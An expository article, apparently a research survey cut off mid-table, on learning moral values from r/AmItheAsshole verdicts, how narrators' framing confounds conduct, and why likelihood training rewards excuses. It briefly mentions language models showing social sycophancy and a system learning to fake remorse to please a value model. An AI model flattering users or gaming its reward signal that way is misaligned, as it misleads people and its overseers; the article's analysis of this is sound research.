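# Separating how a story is told from what was done when learning moral values from advice-forum verdicts

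## Advice-forum verdicts as training data

r/AmItheAsshole is a section of the discussion site Reddit where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The writer of a post, the *narrator*, is a party to the conflict, and the post itself, the *account*, is that party's version of events. Readers reply with a *verdict* on who is to blame. The forum has 2.8 million visitors a week, according to Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. For the years 2014 to 2022, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy in the r/AmITheAsshole Reddit Community*, collected 456,200 posts and almost 37 million direct replies.

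Advice-forum posts describe real conflicts in ordinary language and come with moral judgments attached, a combination that is hard to find. Researchers use them to train and test *value models*, which predict or apply moral judgments. A reward model, which developers use to train another system, can be a value model. But the strangers who give the verdicts did not see the conflict, and they judge it only from the account of someone with a stake in the answer.

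### How a post gets its verdict

A narrator writes a title and then tells the story. The title opens with "AITA" ("am I the asshole") for something already done or "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole") for something planned. The text averaged 381 words in the 7,500 much-discussed posts collected for *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Botzer, Gu and Weninger, 2021). Anyone may reply, and a direct reply should give a label and a reason for it. NTA ("not the asshole") means the other party is in the wrong, YTA ("you're the asshole") means the narrator is, ESH ("everyone sucks here") means both sides are, and NAH ("no assholes here") means nobody is. INFO is a request for more information from the narrator.

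Other readers then vote the replies up or down. After 18 hours, the label on the highest-scoring reply becomes the forum's official verdict. Botzer and colleagues note that such votes are prone to path dependence, meaning that a reply's early lead can attract more votes.

Someone building a dataset can record the official verdict or ignore the scores and count the labels on all the direct replies, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose 100 people reply, 55 with NTA and 45 with YTA, and the wittiest reply is a YTA that gets the highest score. The official verdict is then YTA, even though the count favors NTA. The count also preserves the near-even split, which the official verdict leaves out.

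### Scruples

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, counted the verdicts in direct replies to each post, using pattern-matching rules to extract them. They took posts from November 2018 to April 2019, removed deleted and very short ones, and kept each text as its narrator first posted it. In a hand check of 625 comments, the extraction had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92%. The corpus contains 32,766 posts and 626,714 judgments.

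That is about 19 judgments per account on average, but the median is only eight. If readers are evenly divided between two labels, eight independent votes will still produce a majority for one of them 73% of the time. Keeping only the winning label would therefore often record noise as a moral finding, so Lourie and colleagues train models to predict the whole distribution of votes. They also change the network's last layer, because an ordinary output of 0.5 for a label can mean either a confident prediction that half the readers will choose it or complete uncertainty about whether all or none of them will. The new layer outputs a positive number α<sub>j</sub> for each label *j*. The predicted share of votes is α<sub>j</sub> divided by the sum of all the α's, and a larger sum means greater certainty about the shares.

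The percentages below are shares of individual judgments, not of winning labels. The Scruples figures come from its development portion (2,500 accounts, 52,433 judgments). The last column is calculated from comment counts reported by Botzer and colleagues, who left out INFO.

| Label | Who is in the wrong | Scruples | Botzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | the other party | 54.4 | 56.9 |
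| YTA | the narrator | 29.8 | 29.6 |
| NAH | no one | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| ESH | everyone | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| INFO | undecided | 2.1 | – |

The two teams filtered their data differently but found similar shares of NTA verdicts, though the periods they covered overlap. A model that always answered NTA would agree with more than half the judgments. The shares alone don't show whether narrators mostly behave well, tell their stories well, or post mainly when they expect a favorable verdict.

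### One conflict, told twice

One account in Scruples concerns a door-to-door salesman. The narrator, who already had insurance, saw the company uniform, said "Sorry, not interested" before the man could speak, and closed the door. All seven judgments went the narrator's way. Here are two tellings of that conflict, composed for illustration:

> I already have insurance I'm happy with, so when a salesman in company uniform knocked, I didn't waste his time. I said "Sorry, not interested" before he launched into his pitch, and closed the door.

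> A man in an insurance company's uniform knocked at my door. I didn't let him get a word out. I said "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door in his face. I have insurance already.

The knock, the words, the door and the existing policy are the same in both tellings. They are part of the *moral content*, meaning the acts, intentions, circumstances and consequences that a verdict ought to depend on. *Framing* is the wording, emphasis, order and viewpoint, which could change while the reported events stay the same. The first telling opens with the excuse, while the second leaves it to the end, after "in his face". The first is an example of *self-serving framing*, which makes the narrator look less to blame, intentionally or not.

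Framing and moral content sometimes overlap. A narrator who writes "I didn't waste his time" flatters themselves but also claims a considerate motive, which is part of the moral content. Anyone who removes the framing has to decide how to handle such clauses.

Rewording an account can't restore a fact it *omits*. Suppose the narrator had phoned the company that morning and asked for a visit. Neither telling mentions this. Readers fill such gaps by guessing. Lourie and colleagues note that people reading this post infer that the call was probably unsolicited, although the account never states it.

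Models also react to wording. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, trained a model to score how pleasant a situation is, and it gave "My cup is half full" 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7. Another of their models put the probability of clear wrongdoing at 37% when a narrator "advised" a woman to have her ovaries sterilized, and at 63% when the narrator "commanded" it. The second result is weaker evidence of a framing effect than it looks, because commanding is a different act from advising and arguably a worse one. Changing the woman's name from Lauren to Ruth, which doesn't alter the moral content, moved the probability from 55% to 46%.

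### What later corpora took from the forum

The models in those tests come from work on ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples. For its commonsense morality section, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote about 10,000 short items of a sentence or two, and other workers checked the labels. The section's roughly 11,000 long items are multi-paragraph forum posts, labeled by the forum's own votes. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, removed highly political or sexual ones, and sampled the rest to balance the labels.

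ETHICS assumes that the text of each item contains everything essential to the judgment. This is reasonable for a sentence that someone wrote to order, but it fails when one party to a quarrel leaves something essential out of their account. The 95% agreement threshold does not help much, since readers may agree because the conduct was clear or because the account left room for only one conclusion.

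Other resources took less from the forum. Social Chemistry (2020) collects 104,000 everyday situations from r/AmItheAsshole, a confessions forum, a collection of short stories and the newspaper column *Dear Abby*. Paid annotators wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, each pairing a judgment ("it's rude") with an action ("running the blender at 5am"). The norms in Moral Stories (2021) come from Social Chemistry, and paid writers wrote the rest of each seven-sentence story.

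Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, merged these and other resources into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a dataset of 1.7 million examples. They used it to train Delphi, a model that takes a described situation and returns a judgment. By their counts, about 87% of the Norm Bank comes from Social Chemistry. They used only the short items from ETHICS and only the "dilemmas" from Scruples, a side collection in which paid annotators compared two actions that Lourie and colleagues had extracted from post titles.

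| Resource | Text from the forum | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Scruples, main corpus | full accounts with titles | forum readers |
| Scruples, dilemmas | actions taken from titles | paid annotators |
| ETHICS, long items | full accounts | forum readers |
| ETHICS, short items | none | paid annotators |
| Social Chemistry | brief situations, alongside three other sources | paid annotators |
| Moral Stories | norms, by way of Social Chemistry | paid annotators |
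| Norm Bank (Delphi) | brief situations and actions | paid annotators |

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a critique of Delphi, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) trace three of its five underlying datasets wholly or substantially to r/AmItheAsshole. But Delphi learned paid annotators' judgments of short descriptions, some of which originated with narrators, rather than the forum's verdicts. An annotator who sees "not offering to pick up my friend" avoids 300 words of persuasion but also misses the circumstances that might excuse the act, and still sees the act described in the narrator's terms.

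*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) lists Scruples, ETHICS, Social Chemistry and Delphi's training data as related work, and cautions that examples from Reddit may carry bias into a model's decisions. Such citations show that people still know the older corpora, but not that anyone still trains on them. Researchers do still use the forum itself. Hou and colleagues cite 2025 studies that evaluate language models on its posts, one for morality and another for social sycophancy (flattering or siding with the user), and two studies from 2026 examine its verdicts directly.

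### Who votes, and what they have seen

Both 2026 studies offer evidence on whether a verdict depends only on the account. Hou and colleagues linked 126,716 comments to commenters whose gender and age they could establish from the commenters' own posts. They then estimated how verdicts varied with how closely the commenter and narrator matched in gender and age, controlling for each person's gender and age and for the post's topic, length and score. Commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a narrator of their own gender. The difference was 5.4 points when the commenter shared the narrator's gender but not the other party's. Being closer in age had a smaller effect in the same direction, about one point each time the age ratio narrowed by a factor of 1.5.

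These are modest correlations, and about 70% of comments in the sample cleared the narrator anyway. Still, a match between reader and narrator has no bearing on whether the narrator acted wrongly. Narrators in this sample state their gender and age in the text ("F29"), so a model can learn the pattern. The mix of commenters and narrators also matters, since in more than half of the comments a woman was judging a woman's post.

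Chen and colleagues tested whether seeing other readers' verdicts affects people's own. They gave 2,159 survey participants two forum dilemmas each, from a set of 135, and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating. Some participants then saw how forum readers had split, and everyone answered again. Among those who saw the split, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning that the verdict changed or the confidence fell, compared with 5.3% among those who didn't. Judgments also strengthened more often among those who saw it. The size of the effect may not carry over to forums, because the participants were not forum voters and saw tidy graphics instead of a page of arguments. But late commenters on a forum can read what earlier commenters wrote. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies, partly to keep the verdicts independent, but people can still read the page before they reply, so eight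 votes may hold less information than eight separate opinions.

### Prediction or prescription

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi only models people's moral judgments and makes no claim about what anyone ought to do. They take their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 asking many people to judge many cases and looking for patterns that hold despite personal quirks. They consider this worthwhile whether or not objective moral truths exist. They concede that a model built this way absorbs its annotators' shared prejudices, and they want to correct it with top-down principles of justice.

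Talat and colleagues reject the description, arguing that a moral judgment states how someone ought to act, so a system that issues one for any input is prescribing, whatever its builders intended. They also object to averaging people's judgments. In a contest that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907, the mean of fairgoers' guesses at the weight of an ox came close because there was a true weight to estimate. Morality has no such quantity to converge on, and an average will often reproduce the majority's view, including, in parts of Europe, the majority's hostility to Roma people. Disagreement is useful data in a survey, but it becomes contradiction when the answers are combined into a single code of conduct, and nobody can argue with that code or hold it to account.

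Whether a model's verdicts are descriptive depends largely on how they are used. A model that outputs "about 70% of this forum's readers would clear the narrator" works as an inexpensive survey, and Jiang and colleagues could fairly call it descriptive. Delphi, however, outputs "it's rude" without specifying a population. Jiang and colleagues report that other researchers have used Delphi to steer reinforcement-learning agents toward social norms. Once a predicted judgment helps decide what another system learns to do, Talat and colleagues have the stronger argument.

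Whether framing is a flaw in the data depends on the same distinction. Framing is legitimate evidence for predicting how the forum will vote, because it may influence readers. But a value model is supposed to judge conduct, so for that purpose the narrator's storytelling skill contaminates the data.

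## What the verdicts confound and what a model learns from them

People who have behaved badly have more to explain than people who haven't, so how a narrator tells a story is related to what the narrator did, and readers respond to both. Anyone who compares verdicts across styles of telling will therefore also pick up differences in conduct. This is *confounding*, a misleading association between two things that arises because a third influences both. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, illustrate it with smoking and life expectancy. Occupation may influence both whether people smoke and how long they live, so a simple comparison of smokers with non-smokers misstates the effect of smoking. On an advice forum, framing corresponds to smoking and conduct to occupation.

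### From the events to the verdict

Researchers draw such relationships as a causal graph, where an arrow from one variable to another means direct influence. The graph for forum verdicts needs six variables: the events, the narrator's sense of guilt, the framing, the omissions, the decision to post and the verdict.

The events influence how guilty the narrator feels, and both influence how the narrator frames the story. Someone who broke a promise has a reason to offer an excuse, and will probably write differently if they feel bad about it. Events and guilt also influence whether the narrator posts at all and what they omit, since a narrator needs both something damaging to leave out and a reason to leave it out. Readers then reach a verdict from the account alone, so the events affect the verdict only through what the narrator reports, frames and omits.

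How an analyst should treat a variable depends on the question. An analyst measuring how framing affects the verdict treats the events as a confounder and holds them fixed. If the question is instead how the events affect the verdict, the analyst must treat framing as a *mediator*, a step between the events and the verdict, because bad conduct prompts excuses and the excuses change the verdict.

The decision to post is a *collider*, a variable that two others both influence. Selecting cases by a collider can create an association where none existed. Keith and colleagues borrow the example of a college that gives scholarships only for unusual musical talent or high grades. Even if the two are unrelated among all students, a scholarship holder with no musical talent almost certainly has high grades. A corpus of posts is selected in a similar way, because it contains only the conflicts that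 somebody decided to post.

Keith and colleagues reviewed studies that use text to remove confounding, many of which face a simpler problem than this one. In one study of how drinking affects students' success at college, the researchers had no demographic data, so they used the students' earlier tweets as a substitute. In other studies the text is itself the confounder, as when the content of a social media post influences both whether censors act and how much the writer posts afterwards. The review leaves open whether analysts can adjust for the confounders alone when the same text also contains colliders. Advice-forum accounts raise this problem because the same sentences describe the conduct, frame it and carry traces of the guilt that helped bring the narrator to the forum. Keith and colleagues also warn against adjusting for all the available text without human checks, because nobody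 could then diagnose the errors.

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, study texts that contain both the property of interest and the confounders to adjust for. In their example review, "I loved this book!", the word "loved" carries the sentiment whose effect the analyst wants to measure, and "book" gives the product category, which also affects sales. The analyst can mask "loved" and keep "book". In accounts of quarrels, framing and moral content can rarely be separated this way. In the first of the two invented tellings of the salesman's visit, the householder's "I didn't waste his time" is both framing and a claim about motive, so masking it would also remove some of the moral content.

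### A thousand invented posts

An example with invented numbers shows how far a raw comparison can mislead. Suppose a forum has 500 posts that report a wrong act and 500 that report an acceptable one. Narrators use excusing framing in 80% of the posts about wrong acts and 30% of the posts about acceptable ones, and tell the rest plainly. "Blame" here means any verdict that faults the narrator, either YTA or ESH. *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender* groups the labels the same way.

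| | Plain framing | Excusing framing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong act | 100 posts, 80% blame | 400 posts, 60% blame |
| Acceptable act | 350 posts, 20% blame | 150 posts, 10% blame |

In each row, excusing framing lowers blame, by 20 points for wrong acts and by 10 for acceptable ones. Since the two kinds of act are equally common, the average effect with conduct held fixed is a reduction of 15 points. But if we ignore conduct and compare the columns, excusing framing seems to raise blame by 13 points, because 255 of the 550 excusing posts (46.4%) received blaming verdicts, compared with 150 of the 450 plain posts (33.3%).

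The general formula for this calculation is the backdoor adjustment:

P(blame | do(*f*)) = Σ<sub>c</sub> P(blame | *f*, *c*) × P(*c*)

Here *f* is the framing and *c* the conduct. The "do" means setting the framing of every post, rather than selecting posts that already have that framing. If every narrator used excusing framing, the blame rate would be 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 35%. If every narrator wrote plainly, it would be 50%.

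Excusing framing sways readers, which is why blame falls within each row. But 73% of the excusing posts report a wrong act, compared with 22% of the plain ones. In the raw comparison, this difference in conduct outweighs the effect of framing, so the excusing posts receive more blame overall. With other numbers, the difference in conduct could exaggerate the effect of framing or cancel it, so a raw difference near zero doesn't show that readers ignore framing.

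Published work can move from an association between wording and blame to a claim that wording changes blame. Xi and Singh (2023), in *The blame game*, measured how narrators described themselves and other people in 32,696 posts, and related these features to the verdicts. They report that narrators can reduce blame by describing themselves with less powerful words. The association may be real even if changing the words would not reduce blame. Someone who gave orders or made threats will have more use for powerful words when telling the story, and readers may be reacting to the orders and threats. Xi and Singh did not hold the events fixed, so their data can't show whether readers were responding to the wording or to the events.

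Studies that deliberately change the wording give better evidence that it sways judgment. *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) cites a 2010 study by Fausey and Boroditsky, who found that agentive language (roughly, "she broke the vase" instead of "the vase broke") increases both the blame people assign and the money they think the person should pay. Language models can react to the telling too. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had one model retell 2,939 forum posts from a different point of view and asked four others for verdicts. The verdict changed in 24.3% of cases, compared with 7.5% after trivial edits, a rate no higher than the models' ordinary inconsistency. The retellings also removed the forum's own vocabulary, so the change in viewpoint may not explain all of the difference.

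### Missing facts and selected conflicts

The invented table assumes that everyone knows which acts were wrong. In practice, a narrator may leave out the deciding fact. Suppose two people submit identical accounts of refusing to lend a sister money, but one of them has left out that he had promised it to her. Any model that works only from the text must give both accounts the same answer. At best, that answer is right on average for the conflicts people describe this way.

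Forum readers can ask for more information, but they seldom do so through the formal INFO verdict, which makes up about 2% of the judgments in Scruples. The language models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested had to judge each dilemma as presented. Narrators sometimes respond to comments by editing the post, so Lourie and colleagues recovered the original texts to keep these edits from leaking the verdict to a model. However, some readers may have judged the edited version, and their verdicts would then depend on facts that the corpus doesn't contain.

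The decision to post causes a different distortion, since it can make a corpus unrepresentative even if every post is accurate. In a hypothetical set of 100 quarrels, half the people acted wrongly and 25 in each half feel guilty, so guilt and conduct are unrelated. If people post whenever they acted wrongly or feel guilty, the 25 to whom neither applies don't post. Everyone on the forum who acted acceptably then feels guilty, compared with only half of those who acted wrongly. A model trained on these posts could learn that a guilty tone is evidence of acceptable conduct, which is false of the 100 quarrels as a whole. Real guilt surely does depend on conduct, and real decisions to post are less tidy. The example shows only that selection can produce such a pattern even when everyone describes their conflict accurately.

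Evidence is mixed on how unusual the posted conflicts are. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, sorted 369,161 posts into 29 types of dilemma. They caution that asking whether someone is "the asshole" may leave out acts that are extreme or clearly wrong, and that 44% of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29. But when they surveyed 510 Americans, in a sample stratified to match the census, people reported similar dilemmas. This suggests that the forum's subject matter is fairly typical, but it doesn't show whether the forum has the same share of wrong acts as ordinary life, or whether posters tell their stories the way other people would.

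Moderators and researchers narrow the sample further. Moderators delete posts they consider untruthful, and Xi and Singh acknowledge that some stories may be fakes written to provoke outrage. Xi and Singh kept only posts with at least 50 direct replies and a majority that agreed with the official verdict. This filter removes many posts that drew few replies or divided commenters, where framing may matter most.

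### What training rewards

It might seem that a model with enough examples would see through the framing and learn the conduct. The usual training objective gives it no reason to. Developers commonly train a model to minimize *cross-entropy*, a penalty that grows as the model assigns lower probability to the verdict that a reader actually gave. If a fraction *p* of readers would blame the narrator of a particular account and the model predicts *q*, the expected penalty is

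L(*q*) = −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

The penalty's slope is (*q* − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)), which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when it is above, so the penalty is lowest at *q* = *p*. The best possible predictor therefore outputs *p*, the probability of the verdict given the exact text that the readers saw, including the excuses, the order of events and the tone. Squared error is also lowest at *q* = *p*, so switching to it would not help.

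The table below applies this to the thousand invented posts, using natural logarithms. Each model gets the same posts but uses them differently.

| Model | Predicted blame, wrong act (plain / excusing) | Predicted blame, acceptable act (plain / excusing) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the whole text | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.543 |
| Ignores framing | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.555 |
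| Judges every act as if told plainly | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.591 |

The model with the lowest penalty gives a narrator who makes excuses a 20-point advantage over one who did the same wrong thing and said so plainly. The model that treats the two narrators alike, and judges each act as readers would judge a plain account, has the highest penalty. A developer who chose among the three models by their penalty on new posts from the same forum would therefore choose the one that rewards excuses. The developer couldn't tell the models apart by accuracy, because all three predict blame for wrong acts and no blame for acceptable ones, and so match 73.5% of individual verdicts.

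More data doesn't change the ranking. The whole-text model beats the one that ignores framing by only about 0.012, which might be too small to detect in a small sample. With a million posts the advantage would be clear, and a model flexible enough to use framing would learn to do so. A small dataset may therefore leave a model less sensitive to framing than a large one would.

Lourie and colleagues use the same ideal predictor as the standard for Scruples. They define an oracle that is given the share of readers who would choose each label for each post, and estimate that it would have a cross-entropy of 0.742 on the test set. Their best model in 2020 reached 1.030. To close this gap, a model would have to learn everything in the text that influences readers' votes, whether or not it should. They also tried a classifier that used only shallow features of style, such as punctuation, and it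 did no better than assigning all five labels equal probability. This is weak evidence that style is harmless, because classifiers that used the actual words scored equally badly on cross-entropy. The result mostly shows that simple methods couldn't do the task.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats reward modeling as causal inference from data that nobody randomized. In one experiment, the researchers used a fixed formula to generate preferences from a chatbot response's truthfulness and how well it followed instructions, and they varied how closely the two were correlated in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, the reward model's accuracy on new examples of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On examples where the correlation was negative, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

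Their result gives good reason to distrust a test set drawn from the same forum as the training data. But Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the failure as statistical. The features were never perfectly correlated, so with unlimited data a model could in principle learn what each contributed. On the invented forum, a model with unlimited data would also learn exactly what framing contributes, and would then use it, because framing swayed the readers who supplied the labels. The problem there is using those readers' verdicts as the answer to a question about conduct.

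### Two target quantities

A model builder has to define a correct answer before correcting anything. Statisticians use the term *estimand*, or target quantity, for the exact effect or prediction that an analysis is meant to recover. Two estimands are useful here. V(*c*, *f*) denotes the share of readers who would blame the narrator if an account reported content *c* with framing *f*.

**The effect of framing with content fixed** is the average of V(*c*, excusing) − V(*c*, plain) over the contents in the corpus. In the invented example it is −15 points. An auditor who wants to know whether a forum rewards good storytellers should estimate this quantity. The average depends on the mix of conduct, so it is better to report the effect for each kind of conduct as well. If 80% of the posts in the example reported acceptable acts, the average would be −12 points with the same readers.

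Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, distinguish the effect of telling a writer to use some property, such as politeness, from the effect of a reader perceiving it. The two are equal under three conditions: readers perceive what writers intend, the text accounts for everything that links the perceived property to the outcome, and the rest of the text never fully determines whether the property is present (the overlap condition). The second condition is fairly plausible on a forum, where readers know little beyond the account and other people's comments. The first is doubtful, because narrators can flatter themselves without meaning to and readers can recognize an excuse that the narrator considers a statement of fact.

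A narrator told to "make yourself look better" might also drop an awkward fact, which would change the reported content along with the framing. Neubrander and colleagues draw a similar line between changing one perceived property of a text and changing the label on a whole document, which may bring other changes with it. For verdict data, it is safer to estimate the effect of readers seeing a different framing of the same reported facts.

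Holding the facts constant requires describing them well. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) shows that if an analyst approximates the rest of the text poorly, the estimated effect of the feature under study includes the effects of whatever the approximation left out. An analyst who sorted the invented posts by topic instead of by conduct could still find that excuses raise blame.

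**The verdict on content under a stated framing** is V(*c*, *f*₀), where *f*₀ is the single framing the builder chooses for every account. In the invented example, the wrong act gets 80% blame under plain framing and the acceptable one gets 20%. A value model should learn this quantity because it is the same for any two narrators who report the same conduct.

The builder has to state the framing because every account has one. If *f*₀ were excusing, the verdicts would be 60% blame for wrong acts and 10% for acceptable ones. They would be just as consistent but more lenient, and the gap between wrong and acceptable acts would shrink from 60 points to 50. Choosing *f*₀ is partly a moral decision about how charitably to hear people. Withholding the framing from the model doesn't avoid that decision. The framing-blind model in the table predicts 64% blame for a wrong act only because four out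 of five wrong acts on this forum come with excuses, and its prediction would change if narrators made excuses more or less often.

Knowing the first quantity isn't enough to calculate the second. A builder who added the average effect of 15 points back to every excusing post would get 75% for the wrong act and 25% for the acceptable one. The plain verdicts are 80% and 20%, so the correction would be too lenient on the first narrator and too harsh on the second.

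Both quantities concern how the forum's readers would judge the facts that an account reports. If a narrator left out a promise, every version that keeps the reported facts fixed leaves it out too. Neither quantity corrects for such omissions, for conflicts that nobody posted, or for who the readers are.

### When tone is evidence

People reveal their attitudes in the way they talk, and attitudes can bear on blame. A narrator who writes "obviously I took the money" seems to view the act differently from one who writes "I took the money, and I've felt sick about it since". This is a serious objection to treating framing, as we have so far, as something a good judge would ignore.

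Psychological research supports the idea that people use such evidence. *How strongly do moral character inferences predict forecasts of the future* found that participants judged intentional transgressions more wrong than accidental ones, and wording is often the only sign of intention readers have. In *How bodily expressions of emotion after norm violation influence perceivers' moral judgments*, participants credited wrongdoers who displayed shame or sadness with more moral sense than those who displayed other emotions. Applying this result to written tone is an assumption, since the displays were bodily. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame* (Siegel, Crockett and Dolan, 2017) found that the consequences of an act affect people's judgment more when they infer bad character. A callous tone might therefore make readers give the same damage more weight.

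In one post that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, a narrator describes trying to nudge his girlfriend away from a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four language models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, adding self-justification of this kind raised the rate of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points, although the researchers had designed it to lower that rate. The new sentence adds no event to the story, but it does suggest that he isn't open to his girlfriend's side. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that their persuasive additions mix new moral evidence with rhetoric, so the changes in verdict could reflect reasonable updating, susceptibility to rhetoric or some of each.

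If the objection is right, part of what looks like framing is moral content, and the size of the framing effect changes. The 400 invented posts that report a wrong act with excuses have a blame rate of 60%. Suppose that in 200 of them the excuse reveals a real mitigating intention, and readers blame those narrators 45% of the time. In the other 200 the excuse is only wording, and the rate is 75%. The overall rate is still 60%, but wording alone now lowers blame by 5 points from the 80% for plain accounts, instead of 20. The 30-point gap between the two groups is a response to something that ought to count. A correction that moved all 400 posts to 80% would be unfair to the 200 narrators who had a real excuse.

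The builder therefore has to sort the features of an account before estimating either target quantity. Whatever counts as evidence of intention or remorse goes into *c* and stays fixed, and only the remainder goes into *f*. The builder should ideally do this without looking at the verdicts, because an analyst who has seen them could label any inconvenient effect as evidence. There is a strong case for treating intention at the time of the act as content. Remorse is more debatable, since it comes afterwards. A model that judges people might reasonably take it into account, but one that judges whether an act was wrong arguably shouldn't.

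A narrator who knows that remorse softens readers can write remorsefully without feeling any, and a system whose reward comes from a value model could learn to do the same. A remorseful tone is easy to produce and hard to check. An apology reported in the account is better evidence because it is a claim about something that happened, which the other party could contradict.

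## How narrators shape their accounts and which accounts get posted

When one person hurts another, the two usually tell different stories about it. One possible reason is that people who hurt others also tend to tell self-serving stories. To separate the effect of the role from the effect of the person, Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman asked each participant in *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (1990) to describe one occasion when somebody angered them and another when they angered somebody else.

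When writing as victims, people tended to present the other person's behavior as arbitrary or senseless, and as a cause of lasting harm and grievance. When writing as perpetrators, they tended to give an understandable reason for their own behavior and describe a single incident that was now over, and they mentioned apologies more often. The same people wrote both accounts, so differences in character can't explain the contrast, but differences in the events might. Someone asked to recall angering another person may pick a mild incident, and mild incidents really are easier to explain and end sooner.

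### One supplied story, two roles

In *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories* (1997), Stillwell and Baumeister dealt with that problem by giving participants the story. Participants read it while identifying with its victim or its perpetrator, then retold it in their own words. A control group identified with neither. Because the researchers had the original, they could see what each person left out, which nobody can do with a forum post.

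Victims and perpetrators distorted the story about equally, and both distorted it more than the control group. Mostly, they left out facts that didn't suit them. Perpetrators omitted facts that showed how serious the offense was or that they were responsible, and they embellished the mitigating circumstances and their own kind acts. Victims focused on how serious the offense was and played down anything good the perpetrator had done. The result held in a study where participants told the story twice, three to five days apart, and in another where some were instructed to be as accurate as possible.

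The equal distortion matters for forum data because a narrator is often both perpetrator and victim. Someone who asks whether they were wrong to shout at their brother will usually describe what the brother did to provoke them. In the same post, they can play down the shouting as a perpetrator would and exaggerate the provocation as a victim would. A builder who expects narrators only to play down their own wrongdoing will miss the exaggeration of what others did.

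Baumeister and his coauthors also suggest that such quarrels can start when a victim stifles their anger through a series of provocations and finally responds to all of them. The perpetrator, who noticed only the last one, may think the response is an overreaction. Both people could post sincerely about that quarrel, with the victim describing six months of events and the perpetrator describing a single evening.

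Later research mostly finds differences in the same direction, though some are modest. In *I and My Friends are Good People*, participants read a description of a rude act and imagined themselves as either the perpetrator or the victim. The imagined perpetrators rated the behavior 0.39 standard deviations more favorably and were more inclined, by 0.59, to see its cause as temporary. They also put more weight on the situation, but that difference (0.24) wasn't statistically significant. Leunissen (2021) writes that perpetrators tend to deny bad consequences, call the incident isolated and cite mitigating circumstances, but one of the two studies cited for this is Stillwell and Baumeister's own, so the support isn't fully independent. Adams (2016), in *Asymmetries between victims' and transgressors' perspectives following interpersonal transgressions*, reviews research in which the two parties'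 accounts often differ.

Differences between victims' and perpetrators' accounts may not show up in features that are easy to count. In *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005) collected one victim story and one perpetrator story from each of 112 children and teenagers, in four groups with average ages from 4.8 to 16.2 years. The two kinds of story were equally long and detailed and described similar harms, but they differed in content and coherence. An auditor who checked only length and detail would have missed these differences.

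Two student theses suggest that perpetrators do talk about what they did. *Harming Others and Being Harmed*, with 198 undergraduates, and *Adult Narratives of Conflict in Romantic Relationships* both found that accounts focus on the transgressor's behavior and the victim's emotions. In the second, this held whichever role the narrator had. Perpetrators slant their accounts through which parts of their conduct they describe and what reasons they give.

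### Slanting a story without changing a fact

Tversky and Marsh (2000), in *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories*, studied how people slant a story to suit a purpose. They gave 75 Stanford students a story about a first week with two new roommates, each of whom did nine sociable things, nine annoying things and nine neutral ones. A third of the students then wrote a letter recommending one roommate to a fraternity or sorority. Another third wrote to the housing office to complain about one, and the rest wrote down everything they could remember about one.

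The complaint letters contained more annoying acts than sociable ones, but no more annoying acts than the neutral accounts did. The students had made their case by leaving out sociable acts. They also added judgments that went beyond the story, such as "David is a slob". The slanted letters averaged 4.18 such judgments and the neutral accounts 0.4.

These students slanted their letters because the researchers told them to, and they were writing about somebody else, so the amount of slant is weak evidence about forum narrators. The way they slanted the letters is more worrying, because every act in a complaint letter could be true and a reader who had only the letter could not tell that others were left out. An editor could see and delete all the added judgments without making the letter any fairer.

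After another 20 minutes the students tried to recall the original story, and their memories were biased toward the purpose of their letters. In a later experiment this happened even when the letters included few specifics from the story. *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events* describes related experiments in which people came to believe the stories they told about relationships. A narrator who has already complained to friends may therefore sincerely post a slanted account, and asking them to be honest won't recover facts they no longer remember.

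### Five means of shaping an account

Here is an account composed for illustration:

> My friend asked me to help her move. I'd had a brutal week, and I was worried I'd hurt my back and be no use to anyone, so on Saturday morning I told her I couldn't come. She went ballistic. My sister and both my roommates think she owes me an apology.

If the narrator promised twice to help, and the friend turned down someone else's offer because of those promises, then this short post contains all the means in the table.

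| Means | In this account | What a reader can tell from the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "went ballistic" | that the phrase is loaded, but not what the friend said |
| Emphasis and order | the bad week comes before the cancellation | the order and the space each fact gets, but not whether that space is fair |
| Claimed motive | worry about an injury | that the narrator claims it, but not whether it is true |
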